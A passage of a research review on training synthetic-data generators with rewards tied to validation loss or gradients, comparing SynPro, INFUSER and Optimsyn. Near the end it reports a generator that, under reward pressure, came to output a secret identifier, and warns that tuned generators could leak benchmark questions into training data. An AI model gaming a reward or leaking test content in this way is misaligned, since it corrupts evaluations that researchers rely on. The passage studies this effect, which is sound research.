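SynPro's reward combines ratings of quality and faithfulness to the source with an estimate of how useful each text is to the current model. The estimate is the drop in loss on the text after the model trains briefly on a reference set, the same shortcut that Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu use to select data. Without this estimate in the reward, the method still closed 52% of the gap, which suggests that much of the gain came from rewriting itself. The reference set does not overlap with the nine tests, so this is a fairly demanding test of generalisation.

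Each method trained until it stopped improving, so SynPro used 48 billion tokens of training and selection used 12 billion. Yu and Xiong don't treat this as a flaw, since the aim is to keep learning from limited text for longer. They found that the share of texts that would still help the model fell quickly as it memorised the repeated ones, and that updating the generator kept this share higher. However, the generator had already trained on much more text than the 0.8 billion tokens, so it could add outside knowledge, which the faithfulness reward is meant to limit. The judge model behind this reward rated 96% of the reformatted texts as faithful, but this is weak evidence because the generator was trained on that judge's ratings. An independent comparison of the names in each text with those in its source also favoured the tuned generator over the untuned one, by a smaller margin.

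### Tuned questions versus the validation questions

*INFUSER* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes training on the validation examples as a baseline, which many reweighting studies leave out. A generator writes questions and answers from textbook passages, and a solver model learns by answering them. The generator's reward for each question is how closely the resulting update to the solver aligns with the gradient on 800 validation questions. This reward is a one-step approximation to the hypergradient that accounts for Adam. Both models start from the same language model with 8 billion parameters. The table shows how many percentage points the solver gained over the starting model.

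| What the solver trained on | Mathematics and physics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the untuned generator | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| Questions from an untuned generator with 32 billion parameters | 3.3 | 7.5 |
| The 800 validation questions | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| Questions from the tuned generator | 7.2 | about 7.2 |

Tuning added 4.7 points in mathematics and physics, but only about 1.2 in general reasoning, where ordinary generated questions already gave most of the gain. When Chen, Lu and colleagues replaced the Adam-aware reward with one based on plain gradients, both gains fell close to those of the untuned generator. This agrees with what Thrush and colleagues found.

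The solver trained directly on the 800 questions scored 86.5% on them, but only 38.4% on 9,038 other questions from the same source. With the tuned generator, the scores were 41.9% and 39.2%. The generator therefore avoided memorising the validation questions, but its advantage on new questions was 0.8 points in single runs, smaller than the 1.3-point spread between repeated runs on the full benchmark.

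In *Optimsyn*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a similar reward to train a model that writes instructions for a question generator. They found that synthetic examples could closely resemble validation examples and still do little for training, so resemblance is a poor guide to usefulness. Their medical results should be treated with caution because they used the MedQA test split for validation and also report MedQA as a benchmark. Better evidence comes from a separate set of health questions, where accuracy rose from 28.1% to 38.3%, the highest in the comparison.

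Generated examples can also overfit the validation set more than weights can, because they can reproduce its content. In Thrush and colleagues' most extreme test, Φ rewarded a low loss on one random 32-character identifier. The generator first wrote zeros separated by hyphens, roughly the right format, and eventually wrote the identifier itself, although it had never appeared in a prompt. A generator tuned for long enough against a small benchmark could similarly leak the questions into the training data.

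A small validation set can do harm even without such copying, because it gives a noisy estimate of the direction in which the model should improve. Chen, Lu and colleagues tested validation sets of different sizes with a 4-billion-parameter solver. Average accuracy over 14 benchmarks was 33.2% with an untuned generator. Tuning the generator against 100 or 200 questions lowered accuracy to 32.1% and 32.4%, while 400 and 800 questions raised it only to 33.3% and 33.5%.
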